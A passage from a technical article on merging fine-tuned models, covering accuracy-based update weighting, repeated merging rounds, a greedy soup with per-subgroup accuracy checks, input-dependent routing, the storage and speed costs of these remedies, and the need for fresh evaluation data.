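Rahamim and colleagues found that updates survive merging less well when the base model was bad at the task, so they gave those updates more weight. If the base model's accuracy on task $i$ is $\text{Acc}_i$, the weight of that task's update is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((1-\text{Acc}_i)/T\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((1-\text{Acc}_j)/T\big)}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how unequal the weights are. Suppose the base model scores 20% on two tasks and 80% on two others. With $T=0.5$, each weak task's update gets 38% of the weight and each strong task's gets 12%, compared with 25% each under equal weighting.

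The method needs only the base model's score on each task, and no search. Rahamim and colleagues tried it on four tasks. The two weak tasks kept more of their gains than under plain averaging, and the strong tasks lost little or nothing. Like weighting by curvature, the method can help a subgroup that has its own constituent model, but not one that makes up 2% of a larger task.

### Merging in several rounds

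A developer who can keep training the constituents can also correct a loss while it is still small. In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) merge the constituents after a short period of training, continue training each one from the merged model, and repeat. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this raised the normalised score from 0.706 to 0.857 for task arithmetic and from 0.883 to 0.938 for TIES.

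Their full method, METIS, also gives more weight to tasks the last merge damaged. For each task, it subtracts the newly trained constituent's loss from the last merged model's loss, then turns these gaps into weights with the same exponential formula. With gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.2, the third task would get 79% of the weight in the next merge. Im and colleagues report a large improvement on the worst-performing task. METIS could treat a subgroup with enough training data as a separate task, but they tested it only on whole tasks.

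Training a little more after the merge can also help. Correction vectors did this for speakers who belong to two demographic groups, and LT-Soups retrained the classification layer after merging networks for rare classes.

### A greedy soup that checks each subgroup

The greedy soup adds constituents one by one and can leave some out. The version in *Model soups* starts with the candidate that has the highest validation accuracy, tries the others in descending order of accuracy, and keeps each one unless it lowers the average's validation accuracy. With 72 versions of CLIP fine-tuned under different settings, the greedy soup scored 81.0% on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for the best single network and 80.0% for the average of all 72.

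The rule guarantees that the soup's overall validation accuracy is at least as high as the best candidate's, but accuracy on a subgroup can still fall. In the three-group example, the rule would start with B, whose overall accuracy is 90.2%. Adding A raises this to 91.1%, so the rule accepts A even though accuracy on legal questions falls from 84% to 71%.

Kozodoi and colleagues saw a possible case of this. They built greedy soups by selecting constituents for accuracy, and with the largest model these soups refused at most 23% of harmful requests, compared with up to 68.5% for TIES. The researchers suggest that the procedure may have dropped the safety constituent because including it lowered accuracy. But plain averages, which always included that constituent, refused at most 25.5%, so dilution alone could account for most of the difference.

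A second condition would protect the subgroups. Let $S$ be the current set of constituents and $t$ the next candidate. The rule accepts $t$ only if

$$A(S\cup\{t\})\ge A(S)\quad\text{and}\quad a_g(S\cup\{t\})\ge r_g-m_g\ \text{ for every subgroup } g$$

Here $A$ is overall accuracy, $a_g$ is accuracy on subgroup $g$, $r_g$ is the accuracy on $g$ of the model that people in that group use now, and $m_g$ is the largest acceptable loss for the group. If everyone uses model B and the acceptable loss is 5 points, the merge must score at least 79% on law, so the rule rejects model A. It would accept a second model trained with B's recipe if averaging it with B gave, say, 91.8% on ordinary questions, 61% on the dialect and 85% on law.

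The reference $r_g$ has to stay fixed. If the rule compared each new soup with the previous one, four additions could each lower a group's score by 4 points, for a total loss of 16. There may also be no soup that passes the rule. If dialect speakers already use A, even the starting model, B, fails because it scores only 60% on the dialect. The developer then has a good reason to keep both constituents.

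This subgroup condition seems untested, and it shares a weakness with the original rule. According to *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025), the result depends on the order of the candidates, and a greedy procedure can reject a model that would have been useful when combined with later ones. Extra conditions also cause more rejections, some of them due to chance in small subgroups.

### Different weights for different inputs

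A single set of weights has to serve every input, which is why helping one group so often costs another. Input-dependent merging avoids this by adding a router, a small network that examines each input and chooses how to combine the constituents for it. Xie and Lyu (2026), in *BD-Merging*, use the formula

$$\theta(x)=\theta_0+\sum_k w_k(x)\,\tau_k$$

so the weight $w_k$ of each task vector depends on the input $x$. They train the router on unlabelled images. On eight image tasks, the method averaged 87.2%, and removing the router lowered this to 78.3%.

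Xie and Lyu also tested the routed model on unfamiliar input. When they added noise, blur or other damage to 20% of the test images, average accuracy fell from 87.2% to 78.8%. If that score covers the whole test set, as their description suggests, accuracy on the damaged images fell by about 42 points. A router can only choose among skills that the constituents have, and on four tasks that none of them had trained on, the routed model scored 55.0%, slightly below the base model's 57.0%.

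In *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each component of the network which constituents to merge. They found that merging does almost no damage to some components, such as normalisation layers, but a lot to others. Their method therefore keeps several versions of the sensitive components, and a router picks a version of each based on the task it detects in the input. An automated search chooses which components to merge, balancing storage against average accuracy on validation data.

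The simplest form of routing uses the merged model for most inputs and sends the affected ones to the constituent that handles them well. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of dialect questions and sends them to A, which gets 85% of them right, and the merged model gets 70% of the rest right. Accuracy on dialect questions then rises from 70% to 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70% = 79%. If the classifier also sends 5% of ordinary questions to A by mistake, overall accuracy on ordinary questions falls by only 0.1 points, because A is nearly as good at them as the merged model.

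This assumes that the classifier recognises easy and hard dialect questions equally well. It may miss questions from speakers whose dialect differs most from its training examples, so the router needs its own subgroup check. Published routers mostly distinguish tasks as different as reading digits and classifying satellite images, which is much easier than recognising a dialect in a short question.

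### What the remedies cost

Saving storage is no longer a strong reason to keep only a single averaged model. The table gives results from Qiu and colleagues for eight image tasks, with storage measured in copies of the base network. The two recombined models use TIES to merge components.

| Approach | Storage | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight separate constituents | 8.00 | 90.5 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 1.00 | 89.1 |
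| Uniform average | 1.00 | 65.9 |
| TIES | 1.00 | 72.4 |
| Recombined components, compact | 1.02 | 89.2 |
| Recombined components, most accurate | 1.63 | 90.2 |

The compact version is so small partly because it stores some weights at lower precision. Routing also makes the model somewhat slower. In *MIN-Merging* (2025), five language tasks took 195 seconds with task arithmetic or TIES, and 235 and 275 seconds with two methods that keep extra weights for each task. Those two methods also needed 20 to 34 megabytes more memory per additional task, on top of about 2,000 megabytes.

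A prediction ensemble takes far more computation than a merged model, and the benefit can be small. In *Model soups*, an ensemble scored 81.2% on ImageNet, compared with 81.0% for the greedy soup. An ensemble can also weaken a skill that only a few of its models have.

Joint fine-tuning is the most reliable remedy if all the training data is available. It fully preserved the specialists' skills in *Altair-Nidhogg*, and it lets a developer train on more examples of the affected group. The table compares the main options.

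| Remedy | What it requires | Cost per input | Evidence on subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter fine-tuning | Training data or saved checkpoints | One model | Whole tasks only |
| Training for merge tolerance | Training data and new training runs | One model | Whole tasks only |
| New averaging weights | Labelled examples of each subgroup | One model | Some, from *FairMerging* |
| Several rounds of merging | Training data for every task | One model | Whole tasks only |
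| Router | Examples of each kind of input, extra storage | One model and the router | Whole tasks only |
| Prediction ensemble | All constituents | All constituents | Mixed results for rare and demographic groups |
| Joint fine-tuning | All the training data and a full training run | One model | Good results for four narrow skills |

If one constituent is clearly better for the affected group and the group is easy to recognise, keeping that constituent for that group is often the best first choice. It needs no new training, and its accuracy on the group is already known. If the loss is only slightly over the limit, new averaging weights are worth trying first.

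### Fresh data for the second check

As in the first check, the test inputs must not have been used to choose the merge. Suppose someone tries 20 sets of averaging weights, all of which give a true accuracy of 75% on the dialect, and scores each on the same 200 questions. Chance moves each score by about 3 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score almost 81% on average, so a merge that trails an 85% constituent by 10 points would appear to trail it by less than 5. In practice, the overestimate is somewhat smaller because all the merges answer the same questions.

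A useless remedy can appear to work even if it is the only one tried, because the developer applies it to the group with the worst measured result. Suppose 20 subgroups each truly lost 2 points, and chance moves each measured change by about 4 points. The worst group will typically show a loss of about 9 points. On new questions, that group would show a loss of about 2 points even without any repair. The developer should therefore test both the old merge and the repaired one on the new questions, and credit the remedy only with the difference between them.

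The second check must also cover all the other subgroups, since a repair for one can damage another. If the merged model fails this check and the developer adjusts the merge again in response, the check's questions have become tuning data, and the next check needs new ones. By Singh's formula, one check with a 5-point margin took 619 questions per subgroup in the earlier example, so two checks take 1,238, plus whatever the developer uses for tuning. Collecting these questions at the start and setting some aside is easier than finding more speakers of a rare dialect after the first repair has failed.
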